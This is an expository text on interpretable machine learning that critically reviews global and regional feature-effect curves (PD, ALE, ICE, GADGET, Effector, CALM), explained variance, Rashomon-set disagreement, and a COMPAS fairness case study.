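Heiß and colleagues used simulated data to compare three ways of choosing which rows to train a model on and which to compute its effect curve on. Their models were GAMs and boosted trees that they either tuned properly or overfitted on purpose. The first way was to train the model on all rows and compute the curve on the same rows. The second was to train on 80% of the rows and compute the curve on the other 20%. The third was cross-validation, in which they divided the rows into five parts, trained five models that each left out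 one part, computed each model's curve on the part it left out, and averaged the five curves.

Estimating the curves on the training rows caused no noticeable extra bias, even for overfitted models. The number of rows mattered much more than whether the model had been trained on them. For one feature in overfitted boosted trees, with 1,250 rows in total, the variance of the ALE curve was 0.10 on the training rows, 0.53 on the 250 held-out rows and 0.15 with cross-validation. Cross-validation usually gave the PD curves the lowest variance, because averaging five models cancels some of their individual errors. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the training rows are generally safe to use and that cross-validation is the better choice if a model may be overfitted. They tested only a few features and two types of model.

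Their results also show how large the error from extrapolation can be. One of the simulated functions is $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, and its two features have a correlation of 0.9. For properly tuned boosted trees and held-out rows, these are the mean squared errors of the curves for $x_1$:

| Curve | 1,250 rows in total | 10,000 rows in total |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.301 | 0.180 |
| ALE | 0.047 | 0.005 |

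At least 96% of the PD error is squared bias, probably because the trees are systematically wrong for combinations of feature values that the data don't contain. Using eight times as many rows reduces the ALE error by almost 90% but the PD error by only 40%.

Most of the variance of a PD curve comes from the model. In overfitted boosted trees fitted to another simulated function, the total variance was 0.086 on the training rows, and only 0.003 of it came from the choice of rows to average over. An error band computed by resampling these rows while keeping the model fixed would be much too narrow.

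Regional curves are noisier than global ones because they average fewer rows. In the 80/20 example, where most rows have slope +2 and the rest −3, a random group of 40 rows has an average slope of 1, give or take about 0.3. Two such groups will differ a little even if the rule that defines them has nothing to do with the effect. GADGET also tries every threshold and keeps the best, which favours differences that are large by chance. The finding that training rows are safe to use applies only to a curve for the whole table, where there is no search. When a search has found a subregion, it is better to measure the difference on rows the search did not use, as Herbinger and colleagues did for GRANITE.

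### Equally accurate models with different interactions

Each check so far examines one type of model at a time, but a different type could fit the same data equally well in a different way. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. A Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly the same accuracy.

Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023), in *Performance is not enough*, simulated 1,000 cases with the target $\sin\big((3x_1+x_2)/5\big)$ plus noise. A third feature, $x_3$, has no effect on the target, but each pair of features has a correlation of 0.9. A linear model, a decision tree, a random forest and a neural network each explained 72.9% of the variance in new data. The tree used only $x_1$. The linear model gave $x_3$ a small negative slope, the forest gave it a positive effect, and the network gave it a curve that changes direction. The team chose the settings and random seeds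 to make the accuracies match, so the example shows that equally accurate models can disagree about a feature's effect, but not how often they do.

The four models also differ in whether they include an interaction. The true function has one, since the slope of a sine in $x_1$ depends on $x_2$. The linear model and the tree that uses a single feature can't include one, yet both predict as well as the other two models. The 95% confidence bands of the PD curves hardly overlapped between models, so narrow bands don't account for uncertainty about which model to use.

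*Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argues that a well-trained model may not preserve the true interactions. In its experiments with real data, which involved predicting whether offenders will reoffend, the importance of an interaction varied greatly between models of similar accuracy.

In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) looked for such disagreement in 35 public data sets. They trained up to about 20 models on each, kept those within 5% of the lowest error, and averaged their PD curves. They resampled the models to put a 95% band around the average, then checked how much of the best model's curve lay inside it. In 15 of the 29 data sets with a result, less than 70% of the curve did.

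This overstates the disagreement somewhat. The band describes the uncertainty of an average, so it tends to narrow as more models are included, even if the models differ as much as before. With only two models, the band always reaches from one curve to the other, and as expected, coverage is 96% to 100% on the five data sets with two models. Cavus and colleagues also report that coverage is lower where more of the models are nearly as good as the best one, which must be partly because the band narrows as models are added. Plotting the models' individual curves together would show their disagreement more directly.

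Agreement between models is reassuring but not conclusive. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) treats consistent PD curves across a Rashomon set as strong evidence that an effect belongs to the phenomenon itself. However, all the models learn from the same table, so they can rely on the same proxy. PD curves can also agree because they all average away the same interaction, as they did for Liu and Hiabu's cancelling parabolas. For questions about subregions, one should therefore also compare effect heterogeneity and regional curves across the models.

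### Do the same regions come back?

A region that disappears when a few rows change is a weak basis for any conclusion. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* tests this for CALM, a type of model that gives a feature separate curves in different subregions. The team refitted CALM five times on each of 24 real data sets, leaving out a different fifth of the rows each time. They then compared the results for all 376 features:

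| What the refits agree on | All five agree | At least four agree |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to split the feature's effect at all | 77% | 90% |
| Which feature defines the first split | 74% | 87% |
| The features in the whole tree | 71% | 81% |

Refitting on random resamples of the rows lowered these shares by one to three percentage points. The thresholds were also stable, with a median spread of 0.08 standard deviations of the feature for rules that appeared in at least three of the five fits.

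These figures are encouraging, but they overstate how consistently the refits find the same subregions. Many features are not split in any refit, and each of these counts as agreement on all three questions. CALM considers splitting only features whose heterogeneity is at or above the median, and it adds about eight curves per data set, so in a typical fit roughly half of the features or more have no split. Agreement could be considerably lower among features that do have subregions. Any two of the five training sets also share three quarters of their rows, which makes agreement more likely. Every refit used boosted trees to find the regions, and CALM can't find an interaction that those trees missed, so the test doesn't show whether another type of model would lead to the same regions.

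### An order of checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks and to stop as soon as a difference fails one that matters for the question:

| Check | What a pass makes unlikely |
|---|---|
| 1. Mark the actual cases on the ICE curves, and repeat the search with ALE | A difference that exists only where there are no data |
| 2. Recompute the regional curves on rows that the search did not use | A split that fits the noise in particular rows |
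| 3. Run PINT or a line-up test | Heterogeneity that this learner would produce without any interaction |
| 4. Compare the splitting feature with others that correlate with it | A stand-in among the recorded features |
| 5. Refit the model on resampled rows and search again | A region that depends on a few rows |
| 6. Repeat the search with another type of model of similar accuracy | A habit of one type of learner |

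The first two are enough for a question about one model, because an interaction the model learned by mistake still affects its predictions. A claim about the world needs all six, and even then the splitting feature may be a proxy for something nobody recorded, as marital status might be in the depression trial.

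## Giving each subregion its own curve

A subregion that passes these checks is worth knowing about, but not every reader needs a separate curve for it. Each split adds curves to the explanation, so it should also bring the explanation noticeably closer to the model. Explained variance can measure this improvement because it scores the curves for all features together, which is how people read them. Heterogeneity is scored one feature at a time, so it can't show whether the explanation as a whole has improved.

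### How much of the model the curves reproduce

To compute explained variance, read each case's values off the curves, add the heights to a constant as in a GAM, and compare the sum with the model's prediction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\big[f(x^{(i)}) - g(x^{(i)})\big]^2}{\sum_{i}\big[f(x^{(i)}) - \bar f\,\big]^2}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the sum of the curves and the constant, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction. At 100% the curves reproduce every prediction, at 0% they do no better than the average prediction, and the score can be negative. The score measures how closely the curves match the model's predictions, not the true outcomes, so a high score doesn't mean the model is accurate.

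Regional curves enter the sum in the same way, except that each case uses its own subregion's curve. If the curves are centred separately, the sum also needs a constant for each subregion, because centring removes the differences in level between them.

*How Much Can We See?* (Szepannek, 2019) defined an early version of this score for a single PD function. For a random forest trained on the Boston housing data, the PD curve for the percentage of lower-status residents reproduced 51% of the variance, and the curve for the number of rooms reproduced 41%. A joint PD surface for these two features reached 76%. Getting above 93% took a joint PD function of six features, which is too many to plot. Szepannek left open how high the score must be for an explanation to be sufficient.

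In the 80/20 example, with the feature $x$ uniform between −1 and 1 in both groups, the predictions have a variance of 5/3. The global curve has a mean squared error of 4/3, which is the squared heterogeneity of $x$, so it explains $1 - \tfrac{4/3}{5/3} = 20\%$ of the variance. Two regional curves, $2x$ for the majority and $-3x$ for the minority, have no error and explain 100% of it.

Like heterogeneity, explained variance can hide a small group, because it is an average over cases. If the minority makes up only 1% of the table, the global curve alone reproduces 94% of the variance. Computing the score separately for each group solves this problem. In the original example, the global curve scores 75% among majority cases and −78% among minority cases, which a flat line would describe better. When the minority is 1% of the table, its score is −172%.

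### Splitting twice for the same interaction

Reducing heterogeneity does not always increase explained variance, because a single interaction raises the heterogeneity of every feature involved, as the theorem by Herbinger and colleagues implies. A search that treats each feature separately will therefore tend to split each of them on the other.

To see the effect in the 80/20 example, let $w$ be 1 for minority cases and 0 for majority cases. The model is

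$$f(x, w) = 2x - 5xw.$$

The effect of $x$ depends on the group, and the effect of the group depends on $x$: moving a case from the majority to the minority raises the prediction when $x$ is negative and lowers it when $x$ is positive. One could therefore split the curve for $x$ by group, split the curve for the group at $x = 0$, or do both. Adding up the average effects gives these results:

| Curves | Explained variance |
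|---|---|
| No split | 20% |
| $x$ split by group | 100% |
| Group split at $x = 0$ | 80% |
| Both splits | 40% |

The second split makes the description much worse because the sum now counts the interaction twice. For a minority case at $x = 0.5$, the regional curve for $x$ already gives the model's prediction of −1.5, but the regional curve for the group subtracts another 2. Together, the two splits still remove all of the squared heterogeneity of $x$ and 75% of the group's, so someone who looked only at these figures would keep both splits.

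*Effector*, the Python package by Gkolemis and colleagues, guards against this by making the splits compete. It starts with global curves for all features and adds the split that increases explained variance the most. It then measures what each remaining split would add on top of the accepted ones, and stops when none adds at least one percentage point. For the neural network trained on hourly bicycle rentals, the global curves reproduce 70.3% of the variance. The record of the selection looks like this, with gains in percentage points:

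| Feature whose curve is split | Features that define the regions | Gain alone | Gain on top of accepted splits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | Working day, temperature, year | +18.7 | +18.7 | Accepted first |
| Temperature | Hour, humidity, year | +2.4 | +1.1 | Accepted second |
| Working day | Hour, year | +5.5 | −4.5 | Redundant |
| Year | Hour, working day | +2.6 | −0.6 | Redundant |
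| Humidity | Hour, temperature | +1.6 | +0.3 | Below threshold |
| Wind speed | Hour, working day | +0.1 | 0.0 | Below threshold |

With the two accepted splits, the curves reproduce 90.2%. The split of the working-day effect would have been the second most useful on its own, but the curves for the hour already contain the same interaction, so adding it would have lowered that figure by 4.5 points.

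The hour feature now has four curves. *Effector* first separates working days from days off. It then divides the days off by temperature, since leisure rides need warm weather, and the working days by year, since the service grew between 2011 and 2012. The network's predictions have a standard deviation of roughly 170 rentals, judging by its accuracy and the spread of the counts. On that basis, the typical gap between the summed curves and the network's predictions falls from about 95 rentals to about 55, close to the network's prediction error.

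Gkolemis and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who studies these curves "understands 90.2% of the model's behavior". The figure measures how well the sum of the curves matches the predictions, not whether each curve shows what happens when its feature changes. For example, the best additive fit to a product of two strongly correlated features reproduces nearly all of the variance without showing the local effect for any individual case. High explained variance is most convincing when the curves are averages of local effects and little heterogeneity remains around them.

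### Regionally additive models

The regional curves so far describe a black box that still makes the predictions. One can also build a model from regional curves and use it in place of the black box. The plots then show the model itself in full, as they do for a GAM.

Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues (2023), in *Regionally Additive Models*, proposed a model of this kind:

$$f(x) = c + \sum_{j}\sum_{t} f_{jt}(x_j)\cdot[\,x_{-j} \in R_{jt}\,]$$

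Feature $j$ has one curve $f_{jt}$ for each of its subregions $R_{jt}$, and the bracket is 1 for the subregion that contains the case and 0 for the others. Training takes three steps. The first fits a neural network to the table. The second searches for up to eight subregions per feature in which the network's slopes vary little between cases. The third makes a copy of the feature for each subregion, sets the copy to zero for cases outside that subregion, and trains an ordinary GAM on the enlarged table.

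The motivating example is a function that equals $8x_2$ when $x_1 > 0$ and $x_3 = 0$, and is zero otherwise. Each condition holds for half the cases, independently of the other. A GAM learns the line $2x_2$, which is wrong for every case and explains 25% of the variance. Adding functions of feature pairs raises this to at most 75%, because the rest comes from a three-way interaction. Two regional curves for $x_2$ reproduce the function exactly, with $8x_2$ where both conditions hold and zero elsewhere.

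On real data, the team compared the typical errors (root mean squared errors) of five models, two of which also contain functions of two features:

| Model | Bicycles (rentals per hour) | California house prices (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 132 | 90 |
| Regionally additive model | 101 | 82.5 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 80 | 85 |
| Regionally additive model with pairwise terms | 74 | 81 |
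| Neural network | 70 | 58 |

In the bicycle model, a single split of the hour by working day accounts for the improvement from 132 to 101. The California model is more complex, with eight features becoming 16 after splitting. Longitude is split by latitude and latitude by longitude, and the numbers of households and bedrooms are also split by each other. Each pair may well be split twice for the same interaction, since the method had no step to remove such duplicates. Two datasets are too few to show that such models work in general, and Gkolemis, Tzerefos and colleagues named a larger evaluation as the first open task.

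### How CALM works

The conditionally additive local model, or CALM, is the 2026 successor, which *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* presents. Its formula is that of a GAM, except that each feature can have several curves:

$$g\big(E[Y \mid x]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} f_j^{(r_j(x_{-j}))}(x_j)$$

As before, $g$ is the link function. The function $r_j$ looks at the other features of the case and returns the number of the curve to use for feature $j$. Training works as follows:

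1. Train an accurate black box on the table as a reference model. The default is XGBoost with 300 trees.
2. Compute the heterogeneity of every feature in the reference model. For each feature at or above the median, grow a decision tree on the other features, choosing the splits that reduce its heterogeneity the most. Each split must reduce it by at least 5%, and by default a tree has at most two levels and therefore four regions.
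3. Start with no trees. Add the tree that increases the explained variance of the reference model the most, and repeat until no tree adds at least one percentage point. Features without an accepted tree keep a single curve.
4. Discard the reference model's predictions and fit all the curves to the true outcomes. The fitting is a form of gradient boosting that improves one curve at a time, using only the cases in that curve's region.

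The third step uses the same competition as *Effector* and removes the earlier method's double splits. The fourth step distinguishes CALM from a distilled GAM, because CALM uses the black box only to find the regions, while a distilled GAM learns to imitate it.

All the curves are fitted to the same remaining errors, so improving one changes the errors left for the others to fit. Joint fitting would therefore stop two redundant trees from counting an interaction twice in the predictions. The reader would still have to look at the extra curves, which is a good reason to remove them beforehand.

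Because each feature has its own tree, a few curves can combine in many ways. Ten features with four curves each need 40 curves, which can form $4^{10}$, or about a million, different GAMs. A single tree of the same depth shared by all features would allow only four. If the regions are similar in size, each curve is still fitted to about a quarter of the rows.

The team also proves a link between heterogeneity and error. If the reference model is a sum of one contribution per feature, and each feature is independent of the others within its regions, then the best CALM with those regions has a mean squared error, relative to the reference model, of at most

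$$p\,\sum_{j=1}^{p}\sum_{r} P(R_{jr})\; H_{jr}^2,$$

where $P(R_{jr})$ is the share of cases in region $r$ of feature $j$, and $H_{jr}$ is the heterogeneity that remains there. The theorem doesn't make the selection step unnecessary, though. Contributions that add up to the model contain each interaction only once, whereas the centred ICE curves that CALM uses to grow its trees contain it in full for every feature involved.

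### Hidden jumps

In a GAM, when one feature changes, the prediction changes by exactly the difference between the two points on that feature's curve. This may not hold in CALM when the feature also defines regions for another feature. In the bicycle model with trees of one level, temperature and year each have one curve for hours up to six and another for later hours. Changing the hour from six to eight therefore moves the case along the hour's curve and also switches it to different curves for temperature and year.

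The second change is a hidden jump, which the hour's own curve doesn't include. CALM marks it with a dotted line at 6.5 and an arrow showing its direction. Here the jump adds between 36 and 334 rentals, depending on the case, so the prediction always rises by more than the curve shows. When the direction varies between cases, the arrow points both ways, and the reader can't tell from the plot whether the prediction rises or falls there.

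The effect of a change is exact if the change crosses no dotted line. Moving the hour from eight to ten lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off. The team also computed this change in a GAM with pairwise terms, in which the hour has one curve and seven surfaces. In that model, the effect ranged from −430 to −257 on working days and from +54 to +215 on days off, excluding the most extreme 5% at each end.

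The 80/20 example shows why it matters which of two redundant trees a model keeps. If the curve for $x$ splits by group, both lines for $x$ are exact and the jump is in the plot for the group, where changing a case's group changes its prediction by anything from −5 to +5. That matters little to the reader when the group is something that can't change, such as a patient's date of birth. If instead the curve for the group splits at $x = 0$, the plot for $x$ shows one line with slope 1 but not the jump at zero, which is −4 for minority cases and +1 for majority cases. CALM selects the tree that reproduces more variance, regardless of which is easier to read. Here it would choose the first tree, but in another table the same rule could put the jump in the plot that matters most.

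### CALM on constructed and real data

The team first tested CALM on three functions without noise. Each has three independent features, uniform between −1 and 1, and 1,000 cases.

- **Case 1** is $x_1^2 + \log|x_2|$ plus a term in $x_3$, which is $2\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ when $x_2 \ge 0$ and $2\cos(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$ otherwise.
- **Case 2** is the same, except that the sine and cosine waves are four times as fast when $x_1$ is negative. The effect of $x_3$ therefore depends on two signs.
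- **Case 3** is $x_1^2 + \log|x_2|\cdot\sin(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3)$, a smooth interaction with no switch.

These are the shares of the target's variance that each model explained on new cases:

| Model | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.731 | 0.476 | 0.531 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 0.979 | 0.711 | 0.972 |
| CALM | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.958 |

The first two functions have exactly the structure that CALM assumes, so its near-perfect results there mainly confirm that the search works. Case 2 also shows a limitation of pairwise terms. Case 3 is the most informative test because CALM's assumption is wrong there. CALM cut the range of $x_3$ into four parts, gave $x_2$ a separate curve in each, and came within 1.4 percentage points of the pairwise model.

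The real data are 14 regression and 10 classification tables. The team used five-fold cross-validation and counted a difference between two models only if it exceeded the larger of their standard deviations across folds. The GAMs and pairwise models here are boosted trees restricted to one or two features at a time.

| CALM compared with | Regression: better / level / worse | Classification: better / level / worse |
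|---|---|---|
| GAM | 8 / 6 / 0 | 3 / 7 / 0 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 1 / 5 / 8 | 0 / 7 / 3 |

Where XGBoost was more accurate than the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification. It used about eight more curves than the GAM, while the pairwise model added 14 or 15 surfaces. The pairwise model was clearly more accurate on more than half of the regression tables, so restricting a model to one-feature curves can noticeably reduce accuracy.

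The averages combine very different results. On a table of customers who may cancel their contracts, the GAM classified 88.7% correctly and CALM 95.8%, as good as XGBoost. On a table of household energy use, CALM added about 35 curves but reduced the typical error only from 83.8 to 82.9, a difference within the spread across folds. On a table of a power plant's output, CALM made no splits, although the pairwise model was more accurate than the GAM.

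CALM's record of no losses to a GAM also depends on what counts as a loss. On three small or noisy classification tables, its average accuracy was lower than the GAM's, by almost three percentage points on two of them, but these differences didn't count as losses because the results varied too much across folds. XGBoost was also less accurate than the GAM on all three. CALM selects its trees by how well they reproduce the reference model, so it can copy interactions that don't improve predictions. A user should therefore check whether the reference model beats a GAM on held-out rows before looking for splits in it.

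Deeper trees are more accurate but harder to read. The bicycle data show the trade-off for the hour:

| Model | Typical error (rentals) | Plots of the hour's effect |
|---|---|---|
| GAM | 100 | 1 curve |
| CALM, one level | 74 | 2 curves |
| CALM, two levels | 62 | 4 curves |
| CALM, three levels | 57 | 8 curves |
| GAM with pairwise terms | 55 | 1 curve and 7 surfaces |
| XGBoost | 39 | None |

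The first split brings by far the largest improvement. With six levels, CALM's error falls to 49, below that of the pairwise model, but a feature can then have up to 64 curves, too many for most people to consider an explanation.

### One curve, several curves or a surface

A GAM with pairwise terms adds functions of two features to the usual curves:

$$g\big(E[Y\mid x]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

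Each pairwise function is a surface, which people usually draw as a heatmap or contour plot. If one of the features is yes-or-no, the surface is just two curves, and the choice between a surface and a split hardly matters. The choice matters more when both features are numeric, because a surface can show a gradually changing effect that a split has to cut into steps.

Surfaces are also more compact than splits when a feature interacts with several others separately. In the model $x_1(x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$, three surfaces describe the effect of $x_1$ exactly. Splitting once on each of the three partner features produces eight regions, and the slope of $x_1$'s effect still varies within each of them. Splits do better when an effect depends on a combination of conditions, as in Case 2, where four curves captured an effect that no set of surfaces could.

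Surfaces are harder to read than their number suggests. To find the effect of the hour in the bicycle model, a reader has to add the hour's curve to the right slice of each of seven heatmaps. In a small user study of that model, people answered questions more accurately from split curves than from heatmaps. Koike (2026) points out in *BAM* that surfaces are often so irregular that experts can't check them against what they know. Koike's bivariate additive model therefore allows only one smooth hill or valley per surface. With 15 of these surfaces and no separate curves, its typical error on the bicycle data was 66 rentals, compared with 100 for a GAM and 49 for the best unrestricted pairwise model, but it did worse than the GAM on California house prices. A feature can also appear in several of the 15 surfaces, so the reader still has to add them up.

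Pairwise models predict well. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one from smooth curves and surfaces, and it ranked in the top third of about 30 methods on a benchmark of 300 tables. For 40 regression tables, they also made the test harder by removing a connected region from the training data and testing on it. Their model lost less accuracy there than LightGBM, another program for gradient boosted trees. This matters for explanations because PD and ICE curves often rely on predictions in such empty regions. The advantage may come as much from the model's smoothness as from its additive form, since LightGBM's predictions change only in steps. The model also includes a surface for every pair of features, or 190 surfaces for a table with 20 features, so its accuracy is not evidence that a readable pairwise model would do as well.

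A fourth option is to draw one curve with a band around it. *Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) mixes several curves per feature, with weights that depend on the whole case, and plots lower and upper bounds for the feature's effect. A setting controls how far the model can depart from a GAM. In the 80/20 example, the band would stretch from the line $2x$ to the line $-3x$. Readers could see from it that they shouldn't trust a single slope, but they couldn't see which cases have which slope, because the weights don't follow a short rule.

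Which of these displays is best depends mainly on what the reader has to do:

- **A single global curve** is enough when the remaining heterogeneity is too small to change a decision. It is also the better choice when a split adds many curves and little explained variance, as for the household energy data.
- **Separate regional curves** suit readers who have to apply the explanation to recognisable groups, especially when one or two conditions account for most of the difference. The hour of the day on working days and days off is close to ideal.
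- **A surface** is best for two numeric features that act together smoothly. Latitude and longitude are the clearest example, because their surface is a map, which most people can read.
- **An individual curve** is the most direct answer to a question about one case. A patient who asks how the predicted risk would change with lower blood pressure needs the ICE curve for that patient, not an average over similar people. Hundreds of these curves don't make a summary, though, and each is reliable only where the data contain similar cases.

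A report can combine these choices. For the bicycle model, it could show two curves for the hour, one curve for humidity, and a surface for hour and temperature, as long as it is clear which interaction each plot contains.

The usual thresholds are a poor guide when a small group matters. Suppose the minority in the 80/20 example makes up 1% of the cases, and the feature and its interaction account for a tenth of the variance of a larger model. Splitting the curve would then add only 0.6 percentage points of explained variance, so both *Effector* and CALM would reject the split at their default threshold, leaving the minority with a curve that slopes the wrong way. If the group is patients with a rare condition, for example, it should have its own curve however little that adds to the explained variance.

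## What people conclude from a global curve

Most people who look at a global curve want to know about a particular person, often themselves. Take an invented lender whose model scores loan applicants. The PD curve for the number of open credit accounts rises by 1 point per account, and an applicant who is 3 points short of approval decides to open three more. That decision rests on a chain of reasoning:

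1. The curve shows how the model's output changes, on average, when the feature changes.
2. The model responds to this applicant's accounts as it does on average.
3. The applicant can change the number of accounts and leave everything else as it is.
4. The world responds to the change as the model does.
5. So opening more accounts will help.

The first four steps are premises, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

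### From the curve to a person

The first premise is true of PD curves by construction, and of a GAM's shape functions because they are part of the model. It is less true of ALE and SHAP dependence, which average differently. Readers therefore need to know which method produced the curve and whether its axis is in points, log-odds or percentages.

The second premise fails if the model contains an interaction. Suppose, as in the 80/20 example, that each account adds 2 points for applicants who have always paid on time but subtracts 3 points for the 20% who have missed payments. If our applicant has missed payments, opening three accounts lowers the score by 9 points and leaves it 12 short. Closing one account instead would have raised the score by the 3 points the applicant needed.

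The average shown by the global curve is broadly the best guess about an applicant when we know nothing else about them. A lender also needs it to estimate how the mean score would change if every applicant opened another account. But this applicant knows about the missed payments, and so does the lender, because they are in the table. Hardly anyone asks for an explanation of a score without knowing something else about the applicant.

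A regional curve for applicants with missed payments has the correct slope of −3, so the second premise holds for that curve. In a real model, how closely it holds depends on how little heterogeneity remains within the region. Regional curves describe the model's response more accurately than the global curve, but they leave the third and fourth premises just as uncertain. MCML's *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the Munich research centre where several of GADGET's developers work, draws the stronger conclusion that regional curves make explanations trustworthy again.

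Suppose the applicant now has the regional curve and closes an account. This reduces the available credit, so the share of credit in use rises from 40% to 60%, and the model deducts 4 points for the increase. The score falls by 1 instead of rising by 3. The regional curve was correct for a change in only the number of accounts, but the applicant had no way to make that change without also changing the share of credit in use.

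When several features will change together, readers can use the curves for all of them. In an additive model they can add up the differences, and in any other model the lender can run the model again with all the new values. Both methods work but require knowing how far the share of credit in use will rise, which depends on the applicant's finances and isn't shown on any curve. Regional curves can also add jumps that the curves don't show, if one of the changing features defines the regions for another.

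People cannot change some features, such as age or ethnicity. For these features, the useful question is whether the model would have scored an otherwise identical person differently. Answering it requires only the first two premises, so a regional curve with little remaining heterogeneity can be enough for an audit, though not for advice.

Whether the fourth premise matters depends on what "help" means. An applicant who only wants the loan doesn't need it if the lender follows the model, because the model's response then decides the outcome, though this may stop working when the lender retrains the model. The lender does need the premise, because closing an account doesn't by itself make anyone better able to repay. A patient who lowers their blood pressure because a model predicts less heart disease at lower values also needs it, since they want to avoid the disease and not just improve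 the prediction. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* recommends regional curves for credit scoring and healthcare, but warns that they show what the model does and that conclusions about how the data arose need further assumptions. A curve for "people like you" may make readers more likely to overlook this, because it sounds like personal advice.

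Even when all four premises hold, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A gain of 2 points won't change the decision for an applicant who is 3 points short of the threshold. To know whether a change would alter the decision, the applicant also needs their current score and the threshold, which a centred curve doesn't show.

### Predicted risk scores for defendants

COMPAS is a commercial system that rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica collected a data set of defendants and their COMPAS scores, and Herbinger and colleagues used it to look for groups in which ethnicity or gender affects a model's predictions differently than its global curves suggest. They kept the African-American and Caucasian defendants and applied ProPublica's filters, which left 3,373 of 4,743 people. They then trained a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant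 was in the high-risk or low-risk category from five features: age, number of prior crimes, whether the charge was a felony or misdemeanour, ethnicity and gender.

The global PD curves look unremarkable. Predicted risk falls with age. It rises steeply with the number of prior crimes up to about ten, then declines slightly. The type of charge makes little difference. On average, the model predicts a slightly higher risk for African-American than for Caucasian defendants, and for women than for men. The ICE curves that were averaged to produce these PD curves differ widely from one another.

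PINT, the test that compares heterogeneity with that of models trained on shuffled targets, found interactions for all five features. GADGET then split the defendants by age, at about 32, and split both age groups by the number of prior crimes. Splitting the data into these four groups reduced the squared heterogeneity by 86%, so the typical deviation from a curve fell to about 37% of its original size. Using Shapley values instead of PD gave similar results.

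The curve for age illustrates the second premise. Predicted risk is high for nearly everyone at around 20. It then drops quickly among defendants with few prior crimes, reaching a low level by age 32, but declines only slowly among those with more than four. A 30-year-old with six prior crimes who relied on the global curve would expect a much faster fall in risk than the model predicts.

The differences by ethnicity and gender also vary between the groups:

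| | Few prior crimes | Many prior crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Under about 32 | Larger differences | Small differences |
| Over about 32 | Small differences | Larger differences |

The global curves average these four groups, so they understate the differences in two and overstate them in the other two. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned a bias that makes it assess some defendants more severely. Age and prior crimes contribute most of the 86%, so that figure should not reassure an auditor interested in ethnicity, who needs the figure for ethnicity alone.

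The pattern in the table may come partly from measuring effects in percentage points. Young defendants with many prior crimes have a high predicted risk, older ones with few prior crimes have a low one, and the other two groups lie in between. Suppose that being African-American adds 0.5 to the log-odds for everybody. This would raise a predicted risk from 5% to 8%, from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%. The effect in percentage points would then be largest in the middle groups, as it is in the table. Repeating the analysis in log-odds would show how much of the pattern remains.

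The pattern still matters to the defendants, even if the scale explains all of it. Suppose a court treats everyone above 50% as high risk. A difference of 12 points around 50% then changes many people's category, while a difference of a few points near 5% or 90% changes no one's. The global curve is therefore least informative about the people whose classification is most likely to depend on their ethnicity.

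This model predicts a COMPAS score category, so even the regional curves describe how it reproduces those scores, not who went on to commit another crime. For example, the gender curve shows that the model predicts a high score slightly more often for women than for men with the same age, record, charge and ethnicity. Concluding from this that women reoffend more often would mean relying on the fourth premise without evidence.

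Herbinger and colleagues also point out that they fitted their model to the scores without access to COMPAS itself, so their results don't show what the commercial system has learned. COMPAS may use information that isn't in the five columns, and ethnicity may be a proxy for some of that information.

A flat curve for ethnicity wouldn't prove that a model is fair. The curve shows how the model's predictions change when someone edits the ethnicity column and leaves the number of prior crimes alone. If the police or the courts treated some groups more harshly for the same conduct, the number of prior crimes already reflects that treatment, and the curve for ethnicity doesn't include it.

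A defendant could use these curves to challenge a score, but not to work out how to get a lower one. Nobody can choose to be older, and a defendant's number of prior crimes can only rise. A defendant who waits until 33 also moves into a region where all the curves are different.

### How well people read regional curves

People can only benefit from regional curves if they read them correctly. The paper on CALM, the additive model with separate curves for subregions, tested this in an online study with 25 participants, from novices to experts in machine learning. Everyone answered multiple-choice questions about the effect of the hour on bicycle rentals, each with one correct answer. They did this twice, once using CALM's regional curves and once using a GAM with pairwise terms, which shows the hour's effect as one curve and several heatmaps.

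| | Correct with regional curves | Correct with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals? | 40% | 12% |
| The other question | 68% | 56% |
| Both questions, all 25 participants | 54% | 34% |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 65% | 31% |
| Both questions, the other 12 participants | 42% | 38% |

The last row follows from the two rows above it. Each of the 25 participants answered two questions per display, giving 50 answers for each. They got 27 right with the regional curves and 17 right with the heatmaps. People who rated themselves advanced or expert accounted for 9 of the 10 additional correct answers, and less experienced participants for only one, so the study provides little evidence that regional curves help lay readers.

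The order of the questions also complicates the comparison. Participants first read instructions for the regional curves and answered five practice questions on a simpler model, getting 83% right. They then always saw the regional curves before the heatmaps, which appeared only with the bicycle data. Practice could have helped people with the heatmaps and fatigue could have hurt them, and the team acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects.

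Participants also found the regional curves easier to use and felt more confident with them, but 46% of the answers were wrong. Most people misjudged how long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals, even though they only had to choose the right curve and follow it down.

The study didn't compare regional curves with a single global curve, the comparison that matters most for a reader who would otherwise get only the global one. The result is not obvious, because people would probably read the global curve more accurately, as it is the simplest plot, but even someone who reads it perfectly will expect a commuting peak on a Sunday morning. A fair test would have to ask participants what the model predicts for particular cases and score their answers against the model instead of the plot. It could also ask what they would advise someone to do, which would show whether they notice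 the third and fourth premises.

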